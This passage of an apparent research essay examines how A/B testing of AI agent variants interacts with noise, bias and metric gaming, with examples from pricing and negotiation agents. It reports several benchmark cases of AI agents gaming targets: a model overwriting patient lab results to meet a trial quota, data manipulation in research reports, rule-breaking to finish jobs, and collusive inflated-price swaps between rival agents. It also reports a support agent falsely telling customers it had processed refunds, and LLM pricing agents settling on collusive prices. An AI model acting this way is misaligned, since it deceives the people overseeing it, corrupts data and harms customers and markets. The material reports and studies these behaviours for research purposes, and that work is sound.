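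A variant's behavior and earnings thus depend on its rivals, which matters for what pricing tests reward. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same dependence with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Two sellers with prompts that stressed long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one seller focused only on the short term, and to 7% when one had less data on past prices. The markup was almost unchanged, at 21%, when a larger model was paired with a smaller one, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. When a long-term seller faced a Q-learning agent, a much simpler program that learns by trial and error, prices were only 2 to 8% above the competitive level.

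The number of sellers also affected prices. Three long-term sellers charged 36% above the competitive price, four charged 11%, and five charged 3%. Lee's four Claude sellers charged about 44% above it. The two studies used different models, prompts and demand curves, so the contrast can't be attributed to the models alone. It does suggest that how much two variants differ depends partly on the market where the firm tests them.

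### What a few words in the prompt can do

Keppo and colleagues set the sellers' time horizon with just a line in the prompt, yet the 22% markup disappeared when both sellers considered only the short term.

Subtler differences in wording can have a similar effect. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated an experiment by Fish and colleagues, using DeepSeek-V3.1 in place of GPT-4. Two sellers competed for 300 periods under one of two prompts. Both prompts asked for long-run profit, but one warned against doing anything to undermine profitability, while the other encouraged exploration and pointed out that undercutting a rival can increase sales. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second. With 21 runs per prompt, the difference in average prices is very unlikely to be due to chance.

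Fish and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. They went back to a point partway through finished runs, replaced a seller's notes to itself with text expressing worry about price wars, and restarted the market from there. A sentence or two in the agent's memory was enough to raise prices.

The amount of text an engineer edits is a poor guide to how much the new variant differs. Most edits to Fin as small as a comma presumably have no effect. But when the company let Fin read the whole conversation instead of a summary, the agent started telling customers it had processed refunds, which it could not do at the time.

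### Models under a performance target

None of these pricing experiments measures metric gaming, because high prices that raise profit serve the firm's goal. A direct test needs a target that an agent can reach by cheating.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 tasks, each with a performance target and rules to respect. In one, a clinical trial needs 50 eligible patients a day, but only 30 of the 55 on file have lab results below the cut-off. One model, Minimax-M2.7, treated the other 25 results as probable data entry errors and overwrote them with lower values, which met the target but invalidated the trial.

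Across 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation, as scored by a panel of four language models, ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most models were at 25% or above. These rates imply that the difference between two models drawn at random has a standard deviation of roughly 22 percentage points, eleven times what the shop example assumed. For the nine models that could be compared with their predecessors, the typical change was about 11 points, with four families getting worse and five getting better. Only two of the changes in violation rate were clearly more than chance, and both were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT. Sampling noise somewhat inflates both the 22-point and 11-point figures.

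The same benchmark also suggests that a variant that games in one part of its job may be honest in another. Two of its tasks involve nearly the same work, checking experimental data against a statistical threshold and writing a report. The models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on jobs that an agent could finish only by breaking a written company rule. Six models broke rules in 50 to 66% of runs, and the other six in at most 6.2%. When the team added instructions to keep going until the job was done, and automatic reminders whenever the agent stopped early, the average violation rate rose from 32.2% to 43.6%, with individual models ranging from 1.0% to 89.7%. Half of the added violations came before any reminder, so the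 instructions alone had a substantial effect. Violation rates still differed much more between models than between prompts.

In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), the prompt could matter as much as the choice of model. Language models run six firms in a simulated coffee trade, and two rival roasters are told to reach $20,000 in revenue within 30 days or be replaced. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, was willing to swap coffee with its rival at around 60 times the market price so that both could book the sales. When a second copy of GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 Pro ran the rival, such swaps went through in all three runs. They went through in two runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash and in none with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rejected every proposal. Three runs per pairing is very few, but the swaps are a clear case of metric gaming. Adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning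 about audits or a ban on fraud, stopped them.

These benchmarks are stress tests, and Li and colleagues caution against treating their rates as forecasts for real deployments. The agents in them also know about the target, which an agent in an A/B test might not. In CoffeeBench's ordinary runs, where the prompt asked only for profit, no evaluated model sent its rival a message. Variants probably differ less under an ordinary prompt than the benchmarks suggest.

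Still, suppose the shop also tests a new base model three times a year, with a spread of 20 points. In the weak case from earlier (ρ = 0.3, r = 0.25), those three tests raise gaming by 3.6 points on average, compared with 1.4 points for the year's 12 prompt edits. But the drift from the three tests has a standard deviation of about 24 points, which exceeds even the strong case's average rise of 17 points (ρ = 0.8, r = 0.81). The choice of model then largely determines how the shop's agent behaves, and luck largely determines the direction of the change. Those who say that firms test too few variants are right that a handful of tests can't select reliably, but the agent's behavior can still change.

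### Cheap variants, and which ones to count

Automation is making tests easier to run. Tabacof says that Claude can now set up an A/B test on request, with a person checking the code, and that this lets Fin's team run far more tests.

Writing the variants is also getting easier, and tools other than AWS's prompt-writer can do it. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) applied automated rewriting to pricing agents, adding instructions to their prompts over several rounds. The agents already charged supracompetitive prices with the original prompt. Within three rounds, the procedure found prompts containing coordination strategies that nobody had to devise or write. Agents using these prompts kept their prices more stable, even in market configurations that were new to them.

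A search like this can go through many prompts before any customer sees one. Firms also screen variants offline by hand. Fin runs what it calls a backtest, replaying a few thousand past conversations through the current version and the candidate. Language-model judges can grade them all in under an hour, and ruling out a bad idea takes an afternoon. Only candidates that look good go on to a live test, so a firm may try many times as many variants offline as it tries on customers.

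For the argument about promotions, the right count is the number of variants tested live. The coin-toss firm imagined earlier writes its challengers by the same method as its twin, which would include any offline screening. Screening therefore affects both firms equally, and they differ only in their live decisions.

Screening can still change how much challengers game before they reach a live test. In the pairwise model, a challenger is as likely to game less than the incumbent as more. That no longer holds if gaming raises the offline score, and then even the coin-toss firm's agents get worse over time. A firm that generates 100 prompts a month and sends only the best to a live test makes 12 live comparisons a year. But keeping the best of 100 shifts a trait about four and a half times as far as keeping the better of 2, so most of the change could happen offline.

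How much of that change is gaming depends on what the offline score measures. In a replayed conversation the customer's words are fixed, so a needless discount cannot change the customer's replies, and it helps the variant only if the judge scores discounts favorably. Fin's judges check whether answers match the sources, follow the business's instructions, and pass the customer to a human when they should. None of these checks measures the resolution rate, which is the main metric in Fin's live tests, and the last should count against a variant that resolves more cases by making humans hard to reach. However, Fin also trains some of its components on support data to raise the resolution rate, so it is already optimizing for the live metric before any A/B test begins. The overlap is greater when a firm gives AWS's prompt-writer the same evaluator that it uses in the live test, since both stages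 then reward the same thing.

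## How noise in A/B tests weakens selection

Once a challenger reaches live customers, part of its score is luck, because one variant may happen to get more of the customers who were going to buy anyway. Opponents of the selection argument say that this luck is so much larger than the real differences between variants that a tendency to game the metric barely affects which one wins. This is often true for firms with little traffic.

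### How large a test must be

The usual measure of sampling noise is the *standard error*, which is how much the measured difference between two variants would typically vary if the firm repeated the test. With n customers per variant, it equals σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of individual outcomes. Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many customers.

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the standard rule for choosing n:

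1. To be significant at the 0.05 level, a measured lead must exceed 1.96 standard errors.
2. By convention, a test should have 80% *power*, meaning that it flags a real difference of size δ four times out of five. This requires δ to be another 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff, or 2.8 in total.
3. Setting δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which statisticians round up to **n ≈ 16σ²/δ²**.

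For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, σ² is p(1 − p). Suppose 5% of a shop's visitors buy something, and the shop wants to detect a relative lift of 0.3%, from 5% to 5.015%. Then σ² is 0.0475, δ is 0.00015, and the test needs about 34 million visitors per variant. Lifts this small are normal. Kohavi and colleagues (2026) cite thousands of experiments at Microsoft's Bing, where effects rarely exceeded 0.3%.

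A higher base rate greatly reduces the sample needed to detect the same relative lift. If a support agent resolves half its conversations, the test needs only 1.8 million conversations per variant.

Negotiation agents usually have far fewer cases. With 400 attempted deals per variant and a closing rate of 50%, the smallest gap a firm can reliably detect is √(16 × 0.25/400), or 10 percentage points. Detecting a gap of 2 points would take 10,000 attempted deals per variant. An uneven split needs more traffic than an even one for the same precision, 56% more for the 80/20 split in AWS's tutorial.

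These sample sizes also determine reliability, the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects true differences. If the true effects of the shop's challengers have a standard deviation of 0.3%, reliability is 0.89 with 34 million visitors per variant, 0.19 with a million, and 0.02 with 100,000. With 100,000 visitors per variant and a weak correlation between gaming and the metric (ρ = 0.3), selection would need about 1,500 tests, or more than a century at 12 tests a year, to change gaming as much as drift does.

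The reliability of the negotiation agent's A/B test depends on how much the variants differ. With 400 attempts per variant, reliability is 0.24 if true closing rates typically differ by 2 percentage points, but 0.89 if they differ by 10. Noise can therefore make it nearly impossible to select between minor edits while hardly affecting the choice between two very different base models.

### A 55% lift that shrank

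In 2023, Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised clicks by 55% in a test with 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on the websites of SeaWorld Orlando and two Norwegian retail chains, Obs and Obs-BYGG. They assigned users at random and fixed the length of each test in advance.

| Test | Sample | Relative lift from rounding | p-value |
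|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 919 visits | 55% | 0.037 |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million users | 0.16% | 0.20 |
| Obs-BYGG | 2.25 million users | 0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs | 1.95 million users | 0.73% | 0.09 |

The three tests pooled together show a lift of 0.21% with a p-value of 0.08, which is too weak to rule out an effect of zero even with seven million users. The replications differed somewhat from the original test. For example, they counted clicks on different buttons, and the Norwegian sites changed round buttons to square ones. The authors doubt that such differences could explain a gap of two orders of magnitude.

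The original test was too small. If rounding had truly raised clicks by 2%, the test would have had about a 3% chance of detecting the improvement, and statistically significant results would have exaggerated the effect about 28-fold on average. An engineer who promotes an agent after 919 conversations faces the same problem.

People who run many tests seem to know this. Before any of the new results were available, the team polled 87 practitioners who had each worked on more than ten A/B tests. Their median prediction was 0.1%, and the highest was 8.2%. The respondents were self-selected, but a firm that employed people like them would probably have distrusted the 55% from the start.

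### How many winners are false

The chance that the winner of an A/B test is truly better depends partly on how often challengers are better in the first place, so a p-value below 0.05 does not mean that this chance is 95%. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* collects estimates that about 10% of the ideas tested at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix truly improve the metric.

Out of 100 tests at such a firm, 10 challengers are really better, and with 80% power the firm detects 8 of them. The other 90 have no effect, but 2.5% of them, or about 2, get a significant lead by luck. The firm therefore promotes about 10 challengers, of which 2 are false winners. Without rounding, false winners make up 22% of promotions, a share called the *false positive risk*. The risk is 5.9% at a success rate of 33%, an estimate for Microsoft, and 26% at a success rate of 8%, the figure for Airbnb search.

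With 20% power, the firm finds only 2 of the 10 real improvements and still promotes about 2 false winners, so the risk that a promoted winner is false rises to 53%. More traffic can lower that risk by increasing power, but even with perfect power it would be 18% at a 10% success rate, because most challengers have no effect.

In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte (2022) applied three statistical methods to 4,964 effects measured in 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. They estimated that 18 to 25% of results significant at the 5% level were false, and 28 to 37% at the 10% level. About 70% of the effects were truly zero, and Berman and Van den Bulte attribute most of the false results to this rather than to low power.

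Impatient experimenters add to the problem by stopping tests early. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) found that about 73% of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Stopping this way raised the share of false discoveries among those tests from 33% to 40%.

A false winner may game the metric more or less than the incumbent did, so promoting it contributes to drift. These studies suggest that a large minority of promotions do not select for gaming. But if a fifth of the winners on a typical platform are false, the other four fifths won because they had a real effect on the metric.

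### The winner's curse and its corrections

Real winners also tend to look better than they are, an effect called the *winner's curse*. A firm promotes the variant with the highest score, and high scores come partly from good luck, which does not carry over after promotion. If true effects and noise both follow bell curves centered on zero, the expected true lead is the measured lead multiplied by the reliability. With a reliability of 0.25, a challenger that appears to be 4% better is on average 1% better.

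Firms can correct for overestimating the winner's lead. With *sample splitting*, they pick the winner using half the data and measure its lead with the other half. They can also use the *bootstrap*, which Xu, Thomadsen and Zhang applied to this problem in 2025. This method resamples the test data many times, measures how much the winner of each resample is overestimated, and subtracts the average overestimate from the reported lead.

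Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared such corrections in simulations, some calibrated to tests on the platform Optimizely. No method was best for every purpose, but uncorrected scores did best for choosing which variant to deploy. Bootstrap corrections change the estimate but not which variant is chosen. Sample splitting makes the choice noisier. If one negotiation agent truly closes 52% of deals and another 50%, a firm with 400 attempts per variant picks the worse one 29% of the time using all its data, and 34% of the time using half.

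*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Meta that uses information from past experiments to correct measured effects. The method pulls each effect toward zero by an amount that depends on the test's noise, the usual spread of effects, and the size of the effect itself. In 167 experiments that Meta had later repeated on new samples, the average gap between the estimate and the repeat result was 21% smaller than with uncorrected estimates.

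The method shrinks large leads proportionally less than small ones, which matters for gaming. If the usual spread of true effects equals the standard error, the method shrinks a lead of one standard error to a third of its size but keeps 90% of a lead of six. Mudd and colleagues designed it this way so that genuine breakthroughs survive. A variant that games the metric and has a large lead also survives, because its effect on the metric is genuine.

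### Noise is not bias

Noise averages out as a test grows, but *bias* is an error that remains however many customers take part. In an example from Kohavi and colleagues, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tested rounded corners on a box asking for donations and measured a 15% drop. A statistician found that a bug had made the treatment group's share of the data drift between 50% and 100% during the test. Including more visitors would have made the wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

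Noise weakens selection for gaming but cannot reverse it. Suppose a negotiation agent concedes slightly too much, so it closes 52% of deals instead of 50%. If the firm promotes whichever variant scores higher, this agent wins 71% of tests with 400 attempts per variant, 61% with 100, and 56% with 25. As tests shrink, its chance of winning approaches 50% but never falls below 50%. In the formula for the shift per test, noise reduces √r, which is never negative.

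Measurement bias can change the direction of selection. An error that raises the scores of variants that don't game the metric may lead selection to favor honesty by accident, while an error that raises the scores of variants that do game it strengthens selection for gaming. Price tests have a well-known bias of this sort, because customers or rivals in one half of a test can affect the other half.

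Reducing noise sometimes introduces bias. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data* (Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2021) analyzes 699 randomized trials in Amazon's supply chain. In one typical trial, the most popular 20% of products accounted for nearly 80% of demand, so a few products could dominate the result. Capping extreme values made the estimates more accurate overall. But if a firm capped extreme values when testing a sales agent, it would partly hide the losses from an agent that gave away too much on the largest orders.

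### Does gaming produce larger effects than honest improvement?

The main reply to the objection that noise weakens selection is that gaming may have larger effects than honest improvement. An engineer has to discover a better way to serve customers, but an agent can raise its closing rate just by conceding more. If gaming does have larger effects, strict tests would reject most honest improvements and still pass changes that game the metric.

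Suppose that out of 100 challengers, 85 have no effect on the metric, 10 are real improvements with a true lead of one standard error, and 5 game the metric for a true lead of three standard errors.

| Challenger | Number tested | Promoted on any lead | Promoted at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 85 | 42.5 | 2.1 |
| Honest improvement | 10 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Gaming | 5 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Requiring statistical significance barely reduces the number of gaming variants promoted, but it raises their share of all promotions from 9% to 53%. If gaming variants had the same effect size as honest improvements, this requirement would cut the number promoted from 4.2 to 0.8.

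Whether gaming has larger effects than honest improvement is harder to establish, because none of these collections of experiments separates the two. Effects at Bing rarely exceeded 0.3%, so large gaming effects must have been rare there too. That may not hold for agents, since an agent with a discount tool has more ways to please a customer than a web page does.

Noise weakens selection less in Optimizely's data. In the calibration by Berman and colleagues, 82% of variants have no effect, while the effects of the rest have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points on a base rate of 63%. With 2,850 visitors per variant, this implies a reliability of about 0.88, because a few large effects account for most of the variation. A firm with a similar mix of effects selects efficiently for whatever produces the large ones, including gaming if that is one of the causes.

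Experimenters are suspicious of very large effects, though. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* cites Twyman's law, the maxim that any figure that looks interesting is usually wrong. Its example is a published lift of 337%, based on 3 purchases among 82 visitors in one group and 12 among 75 in the other. The three authors had never seen a lift close to that in the tens of thousands of tests they had worked on at Airbnb, Booking.com, Amazon and Microsoft. They recommend repeating tests that give surprising results, but a repeat exposes gaming only if somebody also asks why the variant won.

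The earlier example of a conceding agent shows how the reply could work. The conceding variant closes 70% of deals at a profit of $600 each, and the other closes 50% at $1,000. By the sample-size rule, detecting the 20-point difference in closing rates takes about 90 attempts per variant. Detecting the $80 loss in average profit per attempt takes about 400, even if all of a variant's closed deals earn the same profit. A firm with between 90 and 400 attempts per variant can therefore detect the conceding variant's higher closing rate more reliably than its lower average profit.

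The reply therefore holds where an agent can move the metric a lot by giving something away, as in bargaining and discounting. It is weaker for small prompt edits, whose effects may be too small to distinguish from noise, whether or not the edits are honest.

### Strict and loose thresholds

How much a threshold weakens selection depends on the reliability, r. In the pairwise model, requiring a measured lead of z standard errors multiplies the push on gaming by exp(−z²(1 − r)/2). The table gives the share of challengers promoted and the strength of the push, compared with promoting on any lead.

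| Rule for promotion | Promoted (r = 0.25) | Push (r = 0.25) | Promoted (r = 0.81) | Push (r = 0.81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Significant at 0.05 | 4% | 24% | 20% | 69% |
| Significant at 0.01 | 1% | 8% | 13% | 53% |
| At most 1.2 standard errors behind | 85% | 58% | 70% | 87% |

Selection is strongest when the firm promotes any challenger that leads in the test. A stricter rule rejects most challengers and a looser one promotes most of them, whether or not they are gaming. According to Kohavi's comment on *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Airbnb's search team used a p-value threshold of 0.01 and repeated any test with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10. In noisy tests, a threshold that strict removes most of the selection pressure on gaming.

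However, strict rules also make a gaming variant harder to remove once it is in use. Suppose each test compares the conceding agent, which closes 52% of deals, with an otherwise identical agent that closes 50%, with 400 attempts each. A firm that promotes on any lead adopts the conceding agent in 71% of tests when it is not in use, and drops it in 29% of tests when it is. A firm that requires significance adopts it in only 8% of tests and drops it in 0.6%. Over a very long run of such tests, the conceding agent is in use 71% of the time at the first firm and 93% of the time at the second. The strict firm takes about 12 tests on average to adopt it, so the strict rule is still safer over a few tests.

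Some statisticians at large firms want looser rules. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) found that the effects in three groups of Netflix experiments were widely spread and centered near zero. If launching a new version costs nothing, the p-value threshold that maximizes returns is then closer to 0.5 than to 0.05, which means promoting on almost any lead. In their simulations, the usual 0.05 rule lost up to nearly 80% of the possible gains.

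Tripuraneni and colleagues found similar evidence in Amazon's data. They split each trial in two, made the launch decision using one half, and estimated the decision's value from the other. The best simple cutoff was to launch anything with a result better than about 1.2 standard errors *below* zero, which more than doubled the estimated financial benefit. Launching changes that look slightly harmful makes sense if the average idea is good, because a slightly bad result is then more likely to be bad luck. The confidence interval for the best cutoff, −2.4 to 0.4, includes zero but excludes the standard 1.96. A machine-learning rule that also used factors such as profit per unit did even better.

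Both studies count gains in the measured outcome. If that outcome tracks the goal poorly, the looser rule also increases gaming, to about four times as much per test when reliability is 0.25.

High launch costs can justify a strict rule. For one of the Netflix groups, Sudijono and colleagues calculate that the 0.05 rule would be right if each launch cost roughly as much as a year's work by several engineers, or if the firm weighed losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. Changing an agent's prompt costs much less than that, so firms with AI agents have a stronger reason than most to loosen their rules.

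Firms also have a reason to run more and smaller tests, which the same paper recommends when ideas are plentiful and testing is cheap. Suppose a firm divides the traffic of one test with a reliability of 0.81 among ten tests of similar challengers. Each test has a reliability of only 0.30, but the ten together select for gaming about six times as strongly as the single test if the firm promotes any challenger that leads, and about twice as strongly if it requires a statistically significant lead. Noise in individual tests therefore gives a firm little protection against gaming if it responds to cheap testing by running many more tests.

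### Guardrail metrics

A *guardrail metric* is a second measure that can block a promotion. For example, the firm might promote on closing rate but refuse any challenger that significantly reduces profit. Thresholds mostly change how fast selection works, but a guardrail can change which behaviors it favors, because it specifically penalizes variants that raise the main metric by doing harm elsewhere.

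Noise weakens guardrails too. In the bargaining example, 90 attempts per variant are enough to show the conceding agent's higher closing rate, but the profit guardrail would catch the agent only 27% of the time. With 400 attempts per variant, it would catch the agent about 80% of the time. A firm could instead require evidence that profit has *not* fallen. That would block more gaming, but also many honest improvements that the firm cannot prove harmless.

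Adding guardrails also produces false alarms. If a firm has ten independent guardrails and each one wrongly blocks 2.5% of harmless challengers, together they block 22%. A guardrail can also only detect harm that happens during the test, so it would miss the later sales the shop lost by discounting.

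## What pricing tests reward

For a pricing agent, the metric is usually profit during the test. The second premise is that gaming raises the metric. Here, that depends on how customers and rivals react to the agent's prices and how much of their reaction the test captures. A test that misses part of that reaction is biased and can make the wrong variant look better.

### Two sellers and 100 customers

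Suppose two sellers share a market of 100 customers a day and have no costs. Both charge $10, so each serves 50 customers and earns $500 a day. One seller tests a challenger that charges $8. The challenger wins 80 customers and earns $640 a day until the rival also charges $8. Each seller then serves 50 customers again and earns $400 a day.

If the rival takes a week to match, a one-week test shows a gain of $140 a day. After that, the challenger loses $100 a day compared with the old price, which cancels the gain about 17 days after the test starts, or 2.4 times the rival's delay. The undercutting challenger is promoted if the test ends before then; otherwise the incumbent stays. If the seller's goal is long-run profit, undercutting is metric gaming, because it raises the score during the test and then costs the seller a fifth of its profit, although customers benefit from the lower price.

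One such promotion can lead to another. If a 20% price cut always wins 80 customers, then once both sellers charge $8, a challenger charging $6.40 would earn $512, compared with $400 from staying at $8. It would also be promoted after a short test.

Long tests can even reward price rises. A challenger that charges $12.50 keeps only 20 customers at first and earns $250, but it earns $625 if the rival follows and all 100 customers still buy. It comes out ahead if the test lasts more than three times as long as the rival takes to follow. But the rival has little short-term reason to follow, because it earns $800 by staying at $10 and $625 by matching. Similarly, in Lee's experiment with four sellers, a model that held the price up collected less than rivals that charged slightly less.

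A longer test helps only if the rival can respond to each variant separately. Suppose the seller runs both variants in one market, each on half of the customers, and the rival cuts its price to $8 for everyone. Per 100 customers, the challenger now earns $400, while the incumbent, still at $10, keeps only 20 customers and earns $200. The challenger's lead grows from $140 to $200, so it wins however long the test lasts, even though the seller was earning $500 before the test began. To measure what the rival's reaction costs, the seller must run the variants in separate markets, such as different cities, where the rival can match one variant's price without responding to the other.

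The rival may also be testing $8 against $10. If both sellers switch between the two prices at random and independently, each faces a rival price of $8 half the time and $10 the other half, whichever price it charges itself. A seller then earns an average of $350 at $10 and $520 at $8. If the sellers happen to switch at the same moments and always charge the same price, each earns more at $10.

| Design of the test | Profit at $10 | Profit at $8 | Winner |
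|---|---|---|---|
| Rival stays at $10 | $500 | $640 | $8 |
| Separate markets, rival matches each variant | $500 | $400 | $10 |
| One market, split customers, rival drops to $8 | $200 | $400 | $8 |
| Rival switches prices independently | $350 | $520 | $8 |
| Rival switches prices in step | $500 | $400 | $10 |

All profits are per 100 customers. The agents and the customers are the same in every row.

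### When the two arms share customers

A seller can get the wrong answer from a pricing test even without any rival. Firms generally avoid charging two customers different prices for the same product, so they often randomize products instead of customers. Each of two variants prices half of the catalog, and every customer can choose between products from both halves.

A hypothetical shop with no costs sells two similar groups of mugs at $10 each, and sells 100 from each group. If it raised every price to $11, it would sell 95 per group, and profit per group would rise from $1,000 to $1,045. If it instead tests the increase on one group, that group loses the same 5 customers, plus 10 more who buy a mug from the cheaper group. The $11 group earns 85 × $11 = $935, and the $10 group earns 110 × $10 = $1,100. The $11 group therefore earns 15% less in the test, even though raising every price would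 increase profit by 4.5%. The 10 customers who switch distort the comparison twice, because they lower sales in the $11 group and raise them in the $10 group.

*Price Experimentation and Interference* (Johari, Page and Weintraub, 2023) derives this bias for small price changes. Raising all prices by a dollar changes profit by D + (p − c) × D′, where D is demand, p is the price, c is the cost per unit, and D′ is the resulting change in demand. For the mugs, D′ is −5 per group, so the true effect is 100 − 10 × 5 = +50. The standard estimate replaces D′ with the change in the challenger's sales minus the change in the incumbent's, which is −15 − 10 = −25, so the estimated effect is 100 − 10 × 25 = −150.

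This kind of interference biases pricing tests toward selecting lower-priced variants. On average, the only errors it can cause are rejecting a profitable price rise and approving a harmful price cut.

Repeated tests make the damage worse. If demand for the mugs keeps responding in the same way, a challenger that charges a dollar less wins five times in a row, and the price stops at $5. Profit per group is then $625, compared with $1,125 at the best price of $15. The mug shop is an extreme case. Johari and colleagues model a rental marketplace and find that a firm loses over 4% of its potential profit by repeatedly following its price tests when supply and demand are balanced, and 20 to 40% when they are far out of balance. This result is directly relevant to selection between variants because the firm repeatedly compares two prices and keeps the winner, but it comes from a model.

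To see whether real markets could produce such errors, they used published estimates for Airbnb, the lodging marketplace. For economy listings in Boston, the estimated cost is $81.40 a night and the estimated price elasticity is −2.33, so a 1% price increase loses 2.33% of bookings. If that elasticity is constant, the most profitable price is about $143. If raising half of the listings' prices by 1% also increases the other half's bookings by 0.5%, a test gives the wrong sign at any price between about $116 and $143. The exercise shows that wrong signs are plausible, but it can't show how common they are because the actual prices and the rate of switching are unknown.

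*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) reports a field test in which Airbnb compared two ways of testing an algorithmic pricing treatment. When Airbnb randomized individual listings, the treatment appeared to reduce bookings by 0.288 nights and guest spending by $37.38 per listing. When it randomized clusters of listings, there was no significant loss. By the point estimates, interference accounted for 37% of the apparent loss in nights and all of the apparent loss in spending. But the difference between the two designs was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence of interference.

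A simple correction works for tests that split products evenly. The incumbent's group sold 10 more mugs during the test than before it, which shows how many customers switched. Doubling that number and multiplying by the $10 margin gives $200. Adding this to the measured loss of $165 gives a gain of $35, close to the true $45. The method fails if demand changes for other reasons during the test, and it doesn't work with an uneven split like the 80/20 one in AWS's tutorial.

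Randomizing customers removes the bias if the shop has plenty of stock. If stock is limited, as with hotel rooms, customers who see the lower price take units that customers who see the higher price would have bought, and the test is again biased toward the cheaper variant.

### Sellers that test at the same time

Rivals' tests can have the opposite effect. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) models sellers that each try small price changes, fit a straight-line demand curve to the results, and move toward the price that looks best. If sellers don't observe their rivals' prices and their price changes tend to coincide, prices settle above the competitive level. A seller that raises its price keeps some sales only because its rivals raised theirs too, but it concludes that customers are less sensitive to its own price than they are. If the sellers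 vary their prices independently, they reach the competitive price.

Prices also depend on what sellers can observe. In one of Light and Wang's examples, small sellers observe a large seller's price, and prices settle below the competitive level even though all the tests are positively correlated.

Sellers' pricing tests can coincide without any agreement between the sellers. Amazon limits how often sellers' software can send it requests, which encourages sellers to change prices in batches at regular times. Many sellers also rent the same repricing tools, some of which reset prices at night, and holiday sales change many sellers' prices at once. A vendor that tests a new pricing agent for many competing clients on the same schedule would recreate the situation in the last row of the table.

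### Agents that ignore their rivals' prices

Prices can become correlated even if they start out independent. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study firms whose true sales are

sales = a − b × own price + c × rivals' average price

Each firm fits a demand curve that includes only its own price. If rivals' prices have moved by k dollars for each dollar of its own, the firm estimates a slope of −b + c × k instead of −b. With b = 1, c = 0.5 and k = 1, it estimates that raising its price by a dollar loses half a unit of sales, when doing so alone would lose a whole unit. Because the firm underestimates how sensitive demand is to its price, it charges more than would be most profitable for a seller acting alone.

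The correlation arises in two stages. At first the firms set random, independent prices, so k is about zero. Each firm then repeatedly charges the most profitable price on its fitted curve. If they all began with similar low prices, their first estimates lead all of them to raise prices. This shared rise produces a positive k in the data, which raises the next estimate further. A shared fall from high starting prices creates the same correlation, so prices stop falling before they reach the competitive level.

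Baek and colleagues work out where prices end up when firms start at the same average price with very little random variation. Prices that start below the competitive price or above the monopoly price end at the monopoly price, while prices that start between the two stay where they are. With a = 1, the competitive price is 0.67 and the monopoly price is 1. More random variation at the start brings final prices closer to the competitive level.

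They also simulated 801 rental homes in Boston, treating the actual rents as the competitive level. Monopoly rents would have been about 25% higher. The median final rent was above the competitive level for most starting points, and in a separate set of runs most of the increase came within 50 rounds of pricing.

This is learning within one agent, since the firms never choose between variants. The same problem would affect promotions if a firm used such a demand model to score challengers offline, because the model would overrate challengers that charge more. A live test avoids this problem if it keeps randomizing prices independently of rivals, which is why Light and Wang's independent sellers reach the competitive price.

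### When simple learners settle on high prices

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, reduce the problem to two sellers that choose between a high and a low price. Each knows only its own past choices and profits, and does not know that it has a rival. Whether they end up preferring the high price depends on how randomly they experiment:

- Two identical learners that follow fixed rules, with no randomness, always end up preferring the high price. They make the same choice every round, so in the two-seller example they would compare $500 with $400.
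- Learners that never stop experimenting at random, and whose choice probabilities settle down, prefer the low price in the long run. Their choices become independent, so they compare $350 with $520.
- Learners whose randomness fades over time can end up either way, depending on the profits and on early luck.

Two sellers can both come to prefer the high price even when they aren't identical. Douglas and colleagues simulated 73,000 games between two rule-following learners with different settings, and 41% of the games ended with both preferring the high price.

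These results also concern learning within one agent, but one of the learners closely resembles a firm that promotes variants. It tries both prices at random for a fixed number of rounds, then commits to the one that earned more. With the profits from the two-seller example, the paper's approximation implies that each extra round of testing cuts the chance of both sellers committing to $10 by about 18%. Longer tests favor the low price here, whereas they favored restraint when the rival matched price cuts. A rival choosing at random does not react, so a longer test only removes the coincidences that made the high price look good.

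Prices can also rise when agents keep facing the same rival. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, randomized whether Q-learning agents kept the same rival or changed rivals regularly. Keeping the same rival raised profits by 27% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels. In an unplanned analysis, prices rose as much when agents could not see their rival's price and so could not punish undercutting. Here too, the effect came from learning within agents, not selection among them. But it suggests that an agent that keeps learning during a test may score differently against one constant rival than against changing rivals.

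### Choosing among trained pricing policies

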